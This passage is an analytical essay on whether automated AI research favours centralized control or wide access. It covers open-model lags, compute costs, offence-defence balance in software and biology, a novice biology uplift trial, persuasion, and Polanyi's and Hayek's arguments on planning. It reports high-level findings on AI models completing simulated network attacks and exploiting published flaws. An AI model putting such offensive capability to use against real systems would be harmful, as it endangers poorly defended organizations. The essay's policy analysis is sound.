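A company that doubles everything it uses to make robots can make twice as many, but a discovery is worth almost nothing the second time it is made. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time, and put the results together. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers join, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to think of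 improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Better tools can relax this limit. For instance, an accurate simulation of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any given time, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to use them in parallel.

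Extra chips let an AI company run more experiments, but some calculations in each experiment have to wait for earlier ones. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, although companies may be able to avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model.

Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Automated researchers should be better at this than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large one-time gain, after which the limit would return at a higher level. For now, copies of a model also share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

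This supports including some fixed delay in the calculation, but it doesn't establish how long the delay is. Trammell's argument is theoretical, and he says researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit rises. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. For defences that people have to manufacture and install, the delay will be longer than the research alone suggests.

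Defenders could also try to shorten the delay. In the calculation with three hundred actors, adding researchers achieves nothing if the delay stays at two months, while a simulator that cut it to three days would raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 67 per cent. But attackers might be able to use the same simulator, which would reduce the advantage.

### How far open models trail

If holding back requires few actors, it matters how long the most capable AI models stay with the companies that built them. One measure is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Researchers score an open model on a set of tests, then look up when a closed model first did equally well.

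Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The gap of 8 points was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag in cyberattack skills for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched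 Opus 4.5 on this task, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It is also hard to tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. If the trouble was keeping a long plan going, the lag may also be longer for research projects that take many days.

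The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found longer lags in general ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In April, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. On one set of high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, Opus 4.8 61 and GPT-5.5 78. A test that nearly every leading model passes cannot reveal a gap, and developers may have trained on public tests. The post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that some companies that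 host open models run them badly, which makes the models look worse than they are.

Later figures do not show a clear trend. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) compared the newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch's cyber index. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) had calculated in June that the gap would disappear on that same day if the trend on one popular index continued. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

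News reports from the same period give mixed evidence. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes a narrowing gap and reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, as American rules limit access to chips and companies make it harder to train on their models' outputs. On the general index it cites, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. A three-month lag can mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly.

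The lag determines how long only a few actors have a capability, and so how much time they would have to build a defence against it. In the calculation with a two-month fixed delay, three actors need 5.3 months to build the defence, so they would finish within a six-month lag but not a three-month one.

For holding back, the leading model's ability also matters less than whether an open model is good enough to cause harm. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 could not gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tests, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained an intentional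 route for the attacker, so this is evidence of a danger to small, poorly protected organizations rather than to well-defended ones.

### What a copy of the weights leaves out

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same automated researcher, but how much research they can do with it still depends on their computing power. Anyone who wants a thousand of these researchers at work needs enough to run a thousand copies.

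Even one copy of a leading open model is too large for a personal computer. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips.

A small organization can still rent what it needs. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models did worse, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that newer ones such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

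A government or a very large company could pay for a million automated research projects, but a university could not. Each agent in the NeurIPS test used less than half of its $3,000 model budget, so one project cost less than $1,500 in model use. At that price, a million projects would cost up to $1.5 billion, plus the cost of experiments. GLM-5.2 cost about 40 per cent as much as Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models reliably solved, so it would reduce the model bill to about $600 million if it could do the same work. The supply of chips also limits how many actors could run programmes of this size at once.

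Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If so, a group that rented a thousand copies of an equally good open model would have less than a thousandth of that capacity. Open weights therefore increase the number of people who can do one research project much more than the number who can do a million.

A defence that takes thousands of projects, such as vaccines against every important family of viruses, will probably depend on a few rich actors even if everyone has the same model. Whether the same is true of a weapon depends on how much searching it takes to find one. The cost of computing would stop most people if they had to explore thousands of possible designs, but hardly anyone if one capable agent and a published method were enough. The second case would be a bad outcome for power distributors, because ordinary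 people would face more danger without gaining much influence over what the world researches.

Governments can also limit computing power. The United States has tightened its rules on renting chips in Asia to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases as a result. Such rules affect a company that needs many advanced chips for months, but they would be much less likely to catch a single customer who rents a few for a week.

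Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warns that controlling computing power may become less useful because people could train smaller models, hide their work from regulators, add new abilities to existing models, spread the computing across many ordinary machines, or download open weights. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year.

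Cheaper computing lowers the price of a dangerous project, but it does not change anyone's share of total research. If everybody's money buys ten times as much research, the company with half of the world's chips still does half of the research. It would have as much influence as before over what gets developed first, but it would find it harder to stop everyone else from carrying out a small, dangerous project.

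### Catching up or pulling away

The large companies might lose their advantage even without publishing their models. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) summarizes *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson. The paper compares a leading model, whose training budget buys 3.6 times as much computing each year, with a "meek" model whose training budget stays at $1,000. Better chips and algorithms help both.

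The comparison measures models by their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. In simplified form, loss = E + A/C^α, where C is the effective computing power used in training, A and α are positive constants, and E is a minimum that no amount of computing can lower. The leader pulls ahead at first, but its loss can never fall below E, and better chips and algorithms bring the cheap model's loss closer to E every year. The gap between them can therefore never be larger than the cheap model's distance from E, which shrinks towards zero.

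The MIT researchers expect similar diminishing returns when companies spend more on running a model. They speculate that, over the long term, no organization may be able to keep a large advantage just by spending more. Limits on chips would then not be enough to control dangerous AI, and governments might also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research.

A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal in a long project. If a project has 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time succeeds in 61 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in less than 1 per cent. Real researchers can correct some of their mistakes, so the difference would usually be less extreme. The MIT researchers acknowledge that small advantages may decide contests between opponents. They are also unsure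 whether their argument applies to models trained on AI-generated data, which might learn to do more than imitate people.

Even if models converged in quality, their owners could still differ in how many copies they could run. Convergence also depends on better algorithms reaching everyone, which automated AI research could prevent, because a company whose AI systems discover better training methods can use them privately. People who change jobs or start competing companies take knowledge with them, but as Trammell notes, AI systems presumably won't leave to start competitors.

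The company could then use its improved systems to make the next improvement. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand a company's automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. In their example where progress becomes ten times faster, about five weeks bring as much progress as a year does today. A competitor still four months behind would then be missing more than three years of progress at today's pace, and the leader might be able to do things the competitor could neither match nor defend against.

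A competitor with less computing power for experiments might also fall more months behind. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that its rivals might act, or threaten to act, to prevent this.

But the limits on parallel research apply to leaders too. Trammell distinguishes three cases, depending on how fast the means of coordinating researchers improve. If they improve at least as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, AI progress can accelerate as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology as a whole, progress accelerates less sharply. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the last case, a leader with ten times as many automated researchers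 might gain little from most of them, and competitors could stay close by copying its results.

Computing power for experiments may be another limit. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that if they do, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause runaway progress.

So far, the lag of open models doesn't give either side much support. Anthropic reported that the share of its research that AI completed with little supervision rose sharply between March and August 2026, but estimates of the lag made since then still range from about three to seven months. If automated research were already widening the leaders' advantage, we might expect a clearer increase in the lag. However, people still supervise most of the work, and companies may have unreleased systems that are more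 capable.

Both arguments could be right at different times. Automated research might widen the lead for several years before diminishing returns allowed others to catch up. However, a company or state that gained a decisive advantage in the meantime could stop them, for instance by cutting off their chip supply or disabling their data centres.

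## Whether protection keeps up when everyone can do research

If many people have automated researchers, attackers and defenders will both be able to do more research. Whether everyone else ends up safer depends on which side gains more from it and how quickly people can put the resulting defences in place. In software, attackers and defenders could stay roughly even. In biology, much of the work to protect people happens outside the laboratory, where automated research speeds it up less.

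### How the balance changes with investment

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with how hard it is to prevent that harm. Military scholars often express it as a ratio of spending. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this assumes a fixed ratio, so that an attacker would need $6 million to defeat $2 million of defence. They ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

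A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little protection, because an invading army will go through the gap. Finishing the wall makes it far more than twice as effective. France did not extend the fortifications of the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German army took advantage of the gap in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

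This pattern appears only if the number of places to attack is limited, so that the defender can eventually cover nearly all of them. The defender must also be able to hold a covered place against an equal force. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against swarms of drones may meet their conditions, but that missile defence probably does not.

Some people doubt that new technology changes the balance between offense and defense much, because deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that these deaths do not measure the balance. The number of deaths also depends on how often people choose to fight, and we can learn little from a record mostly of wars between organized groups about a weapon that one person could make.

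Wide access to automated researchers raises investment in both attack and defense, possibly past the point where more research starts to help defenders. But it also increases the number of attackers, and each needs to find only one gap.

### Finding flaws in software

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyberattacks concerns "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix them do not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defenders enough to find D, and each side finds a random selection. If neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number of zero days is A × (N − D)/N.

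If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker will have about nine that the defenders missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker will have about 25, the most possible when both sides find the same number. If each finds 90, the number falls to about nine, and it reaches zero when the defenders find them all. Better tools for finding flaws could therefore help either side, depending on how many flaws the defenders already find.

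The selections may not be random, though. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that different automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defenders, because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw defenders have already fixed. Power distributors could use this to argue for wide access. If attackers and defenders rent the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, while an attacker with a better private model could find flaws that nobody else can.

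The number of attackers still matters until the defenders have found almost everything. Suppose they have found 95 of the 100 flaws, and each attacker independently finds a tenth of all the flaws. One attacker has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the remaining five, and twenty attackers together are practically certain to. Even if only one flaw remained, the twenty would have an 88 per cent chance of finding it. New code also keeps adding flaws, which this model leaves out, so the defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

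CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, judges that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, by letting defenders do more work and respond to attacks as they happen. It warns that this may change if, for example, the best models become expensive to run, because well-funded attackers could spend heavily on a few valuable targets while defenders have much more to cover. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that deciding which side is ahead is very useful, since people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the amount of damage and the difficulty of an attack. The aim is still to shift the balance towards defence, whichever side is ahead.

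### Getting people to install the fix

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being dangerous once the defenders find it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that this is unrealistic for most organizations. Companies such as Google employ large security teams and can respond quickly to new research, but many others run old software, have too few security staff and install updates late. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication.

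Such delays allowed the WannaCry attack of 2017 to lock the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and cause more than $4 billion in losses. The attack used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier.

In the same year, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used for its websites. Its staff began updating at once and thought they had finished within days, but they missed one old application. Attackers got in through it about two months later, and the company took another 76 days to notice. By then the attackers had stolen records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax several years before to automate its updates and keep an accurate list of its systems, but it had not done so.

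Releasing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In the past, turning that information into a working attack usually took skill and time, so organizations had a while to update. AI shortens this period. One of the paper's authors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, using only their public descriptions and the code's change history.

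This changes the result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model for anyone who does not update, because more research by both sides leaves them more exposed. Suppose every published fix reveals its flaw, and an organization installs no fixes. Attackers can then use any flaw that either side finds. With 100 flaws, if each side finds 50, attackers can use about 25 against an organization that is up to date and about 75 against one that never updates. If each side finds 90, the first number falls to about nine and the second rises to about 99.

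AI can help slow organizations too. Murphy and Stone expect it to check new code before anyone uses it, spot suspicious activity on a network, and track which machines need updating, a step that might have prevented the Equifax breach. In the long run they expect defenders to have a decisive advantage in detecting intruders. Writing fixes faster will help less, because that is not the main source of delay. A Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software found that developers fixed about 97 per cent of the flaws it found within its deadline, normally 90 days.

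Some of the remaining delay is outside an organization's control. After researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, developers of web servers and browsers fixed their products quickly. But many industrial control systems and other devices contained the same software. Their owners had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to test and release an update, or never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

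Meanwhile, the attacks are improving quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts.

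The simulated networks were small, and the models started with access to them. As in the Kimi K3 test, the networks had no active defenders, so the results are most relevant to the slow organizations that Murphy and Stone describe.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the new trend predicted. AISI does not know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster progress. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold in two years, the time Equifax spent on a security programme that it had not finished when the attackers arrived.

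Keeping a model from the public gives organizations more time, but perhaps not much. On 30 April the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. A head start of a few weeks helps a company that updates its systems in days, but it does little for a hospital that takes months, unless someone else updates the hospital's systems in that time.

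### Why vaccines are slower than viruses

Chan and colleagues think attacks and defences could both advance at the speed of AI in largely digital areas such as cybersecurity. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

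Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio and colleagues, 2025). They identified five broad asymmetries between attackers and defenders, which Turner (2025) summarizes in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Four of them favour the attacker. Pathogens spread faster than people can develop, approve and deliver vaccines. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while billions of vaccine doses cost billions of dollars. An attacker can choose any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered variant, so defenders have to prepare for them all. An attacker can also keep trying after many failures, and a single success could cause a catastrophe.

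Defenders such as governments, universities and drug companies have more money, equipment and knowledge than attackers, and they can work openly. Wide access to automated researchers would weaken this advantage by giving attackers some of the expertise they lack. Defenders would keep some of their advantage, because attackers would still need a laboratory and would still have to hide their work.

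The list does not include the size of each asymmetry, and some matter less with the right defence. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, more vaccine research may never turn the balance in defenders' favour, because there are too many possible pathogens for separate vaccines to cover them all. But the number of buildings is limited, and each one fitted with Buterin's air filters is better protected against many pathogens at once. Turner recommends investing in broad defences of this kind, and Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, look for physical measures that could protect the public from especially difficult biological threats.

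Such measures also give vaccine makers more time, even if they cannot stop an outbreak. Suppose that infections double every five days and people need 100 days to produce a vaccine. One infection would become about a million by then. If filters and masks lengthened the doubling time to ten days, it would become about a thousand. But somebody has to pay for the filters and masks before an emergency.

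Governments sometimes stop paying for defences that have worked. In War on the Rocks (2026), an RNA biologist whose laboratory contributed to the design of Moderna's Covid vaccine called on Congress to restore recently cut funding for mRNA research, and on the Pentagon to prioritize mRNA manufacturing for biodefence. The biologist co-founded an organization that promotes mRNA medicines and so has an interest in the recommendation, but the cuts are a reason to doubt that public laboratories will use their advantage in money and equipment. Cheaper research would lower the cost of designing a vaccine, but a government would still have to pay for a factory that may stand idle.

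RAND published a plan in August 2026 that combines defences with limits on access. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the plan's nine measures would restrict dangerous information, disrupt the supply of materials, detect misuse early and deter attacks. RAND counts preparations for an outbreak as a form of deterrence, since an attacker has less to gain if the public is well protected. Buterin made a similar argument for incomplete defences.

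Deterrence works less well against someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and does not care about the consequences. The forum post *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* raises a different worry, that defensive technology will do little to stop great powers from using the same technologies as weapons. It argues that people concerned about catastrophes put too much effort into speeding up defences, which can create its own risks, and too little into political institutions that can investigate and deal with threats.

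### What a laboratory trial found

The case for restricting access in biology depends on AI making it substantially easier to produce a pathogen. The best direct evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to complete tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Nobody taught them how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed.

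The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

People with AI did seem to get further before they failed. They reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked at a higher rate than the other group. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

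The models were least useful for assembling DNA, because they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19 per cent of people without AI and 40 per cent of people with it would complete the core tasks. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The participants' job was also easier than a real attacker's in some ways, because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

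Because of other limits, the trial may understate the danger. Tools that automate laboratory work could replace some of the manual skill, and later models may make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues say that newer models designed for biology already make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about people with scientific training, who can ask better questions and recognize a bad answer. An attacker who has a biology degree but lacks a few skills might gain much more from AI than an undergraduate with no laboratory experience.

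A low success rate is also less reassuring when more people try. If 5 per cent of serious attempts succeeded, ten attempts would have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred would almost certainly produce one. Nobody knows how many people would try, and the trial's success rate does not apply directly to real attacks.

Before the trial's results were known, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already help motivated people develop biological weapons. They based this on examples of the guidance that models could give. Their conclusion does not necessarily conflict with the trial's, because a model can give good instructions that a beginner cannot carry out. But the trial suggests that written answers are weak evidence of what people can do at a laboratory bench.

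In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. In August 2026, the RAND plan's lead author told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. If that is right, governments still have time to prepare, but this is a judgment about thresholds, not a measurement of how much today's models help.

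### Persuasion

Buterin notes that people often cannot agree on who the attacker is in persuasion. Most people want every security flaw fixed, but they could not agree on which arguments to block, and a government with the power to block them might start with its critics' arguments.

Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, content written by AI can be as persuasive as content written by people. If everyone can produce it, rival groups can answer one another, although the public may see so much of it that they stop trusting anything. If one company or government has a far more persuasive AI than anybody else, nobody can answer it on equal terms. Wide access therefore seems safer when the main danger is one actor persuading everyone. It helps less against fraud, because a criminal needs to fool only one person and nobody else sees the message.

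Kokotajlo doubts that anyone could build Buterin's loyal AI adviser in time. Even if someone did, it would spread slowly, because people would have to get one, trust it and consult it before they were deceived. Experiments on AI persuasion cannot settle whether such advisers would protect people in time, because they measure only how persuasive AI is.

### Which camp each domain favours

| Domain | Who gains from wide access | What delays defence | Strength of the evidence |
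|---|---|---|---|
| Software that people update quickly | Probably defenders, once they find most flaws | Finding the last flaws, and new code that adds more | Moderate: a simple model and expert judgment, but few tests against active defenders |
| Software that people update slowly | Attackers, at least for several years | Old systems, too few staff and slow suppliers | Good on the delays; weaker on how many more attacks AI will cause |
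| Biology | Possibly attackers, because they lack expertise more than defenders do | Testing, manufacturing and delivering vaccines; refitting buildings | Good on the delays; weak on how much current AI helps attackers |
| Persuasion | Rival groups that can answer one another, but also fraudsters | Getting people to use and trust protective tools | Weak: experiments measure persuasion but not protection |

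For software that people update quickly, the evidence favours defensive accelerationists and power distributors, since restricting access would keep useful tools from defenders. The case for central control would be stronger if models, in tests, broke into networks with active defenders nearly as often as they complete AISI's simulations.

Centralizers have a reason to delay the release of the best hacking models when organizations are slow to update their systems, but the delay helps only if someone updates those systems in the meantime. The most useful measurement would compare how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its fix is published with how long hospitals, local governments and small companies take to install the fix. If most of these organizations installed fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws, the reason for delay would largely disappear.

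Centralizers have a stronger case in biology than in the other domains, at least for restricting models that can help people make pathogens, though several companies could apply the same restrictions. Defensive accelerationists also have a strong case for filters and other broad defences, which would protect people even if the restrictions failed.

A larger trial with current models could weaken or strengthen the case for restrictions. If about 7 per cent of beginners succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. The trial should also include people with some scientific training. To test defences, researchers could measure how much filters reduce infections in ordinary buildings. If the reduction is large, and governments can refit most buildings within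 a few years, wide access to biological research would be much less dangerous.

The case of persuasion weakly supports power distributors. A useful experiment would expose people to a highly persuasive AI, give some of them an adviser running on a less capable model, and check their beliefs several weeks later. If the weaker adviser protected them, people would not need equal access to the best models to be safe from manipulation. If only an equally capable adviser worked, preventing anyone from having exclusive access to the best model would matter much more.

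## Whether those in control would choose well

Steering research helps only if whoever steers it picks good projects. A government might put most of its automated researchers on vaccines against one family of viruses, only for the next pandemic to come from another. Long before anyone could automate research, scientists and economists disagreed about whether a central authority can know enough to choose well, and whether researchers who choose for themselves do any better.

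### Planned science and the republic of science

The British physicist J. D. Bernal wanted society to direct science deliberately. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) argued that hunger, disease and war continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He thought a serious, well-funded scientific effort could also remove many evils still considered incurable. According to a review of his January 1939 book of the same title, also headed *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal's practical complaints included a lack of coordination between universities and too little money for biology.

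Bernal did not want officials to give scientists orders. He thought scientists already worked willingly towards a common purpose, because each depended on the others, and that "not orders, but advice" guided them. He also expected science to keep producing radical changes that nobody could predict.

Other supporters of planning went further. In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a former professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, recalls a London meeting in January 1943 at which many distinguished scientists decided that research should no longer be an end in itself. Reports of successful planning in the Soviet Union had encouraged them. Polanyi sympathized with their motives but called their aim impossible and "indeed nonsensical".

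He explains why with an enormous jigsaw puzzle that several helpers have to finish quickly. If each takes a share of the pieces away to work alone, few of those pieces will fit together. If each gets a full copy, the group will do little better than its best member. They will do far better working on one puzzle in sight of one another, because whenever someone adds a piece, everyone can look for the next step it makes possible. Scientists coordinate this way by reading one another's results, and a director would limit the whole group to what one person could think of.

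Polanyi adds that each scientist understands only a tiny fraction of science but can judge work in neighbouring fields. These overlapping judgments form chains that connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Scientists can therefore reach a collective opinion about which people and subjects deserve support, even though none of them knows enough to form it alone.

His best example of how little anyone can foresee comes from January 1945, when a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell about practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, but the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein could not have planned for it when he began working on relativity fifty years earlier, because the bomb also depended on a dozen or more discoveries that nobody had made by then.

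Polanyi's evidence that coordination fails is weaker. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the society sent its recommendations to the universities, with almost no effect. One called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, which should have concerned Polanyi directly, but nobody at Manchester ever mentioned it to him. This shows that an advisory body without money or authority achieved little, but an organization that owned most of the world's research capacity would not have to persuade universities.

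Polanyi also leaves out the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories, and accepts that in an emergency scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest. So his argument doesn't cover much of the work on vaccine factories, air filters and software repairs. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Hartl (2012) takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

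Of pure science, though, Polanyi wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," and he pointed out that the Soviet Union had stopped research in genetics for 25 years. If he is right, a central authority could hold back research on pathogens but could not order the discovery needed for a universal vaccine. Sandberg, who prefers speeding up to holding back, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from cases such as solar panels and the Apollo programme. Both can be right, because Sandberg's successes mostly built on existing science, while Polanyi was writing about discoveries nobody can describe beforehand.

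Scientists left to choose for themselves could also delay important work. Polanyi says they judge work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality, which depends on how much it surprises other scientists. A trial of air filters in ordinary schools would surprise hardly anyone, so scientists could follow these standards perfectly and still not run it until after someone had released an engineered virus.

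### Whether AI gives planners the missing knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about whole economies in 1945. He said nobody can collect all the knowledge needed for good decisions in one place, because much of it is local, changes quickly or is hard to put into words. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case by turning more local knowledge into data that people can copy and send elsewhere, and by letting a central decision-maker process far more data at once.

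They model a headquarters and N local managers, such as the managers of a chain of cafés. Coordination from the centre multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. Without headquarters, a manager could still obtain a fraction α of the uncoordinated value. Headquarters can keep track of only K cafés. If the managers are alike and can pass on what they know, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

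λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of ten, coordination has to multiply the value of effort about twelvefold to satisfy the condition. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, a gain of just over 20 per cent is enough. But if the managers cannot pass on their knowledge, the model implies that they should own the cafés instead, since owners have more reason to learn what their customers want.

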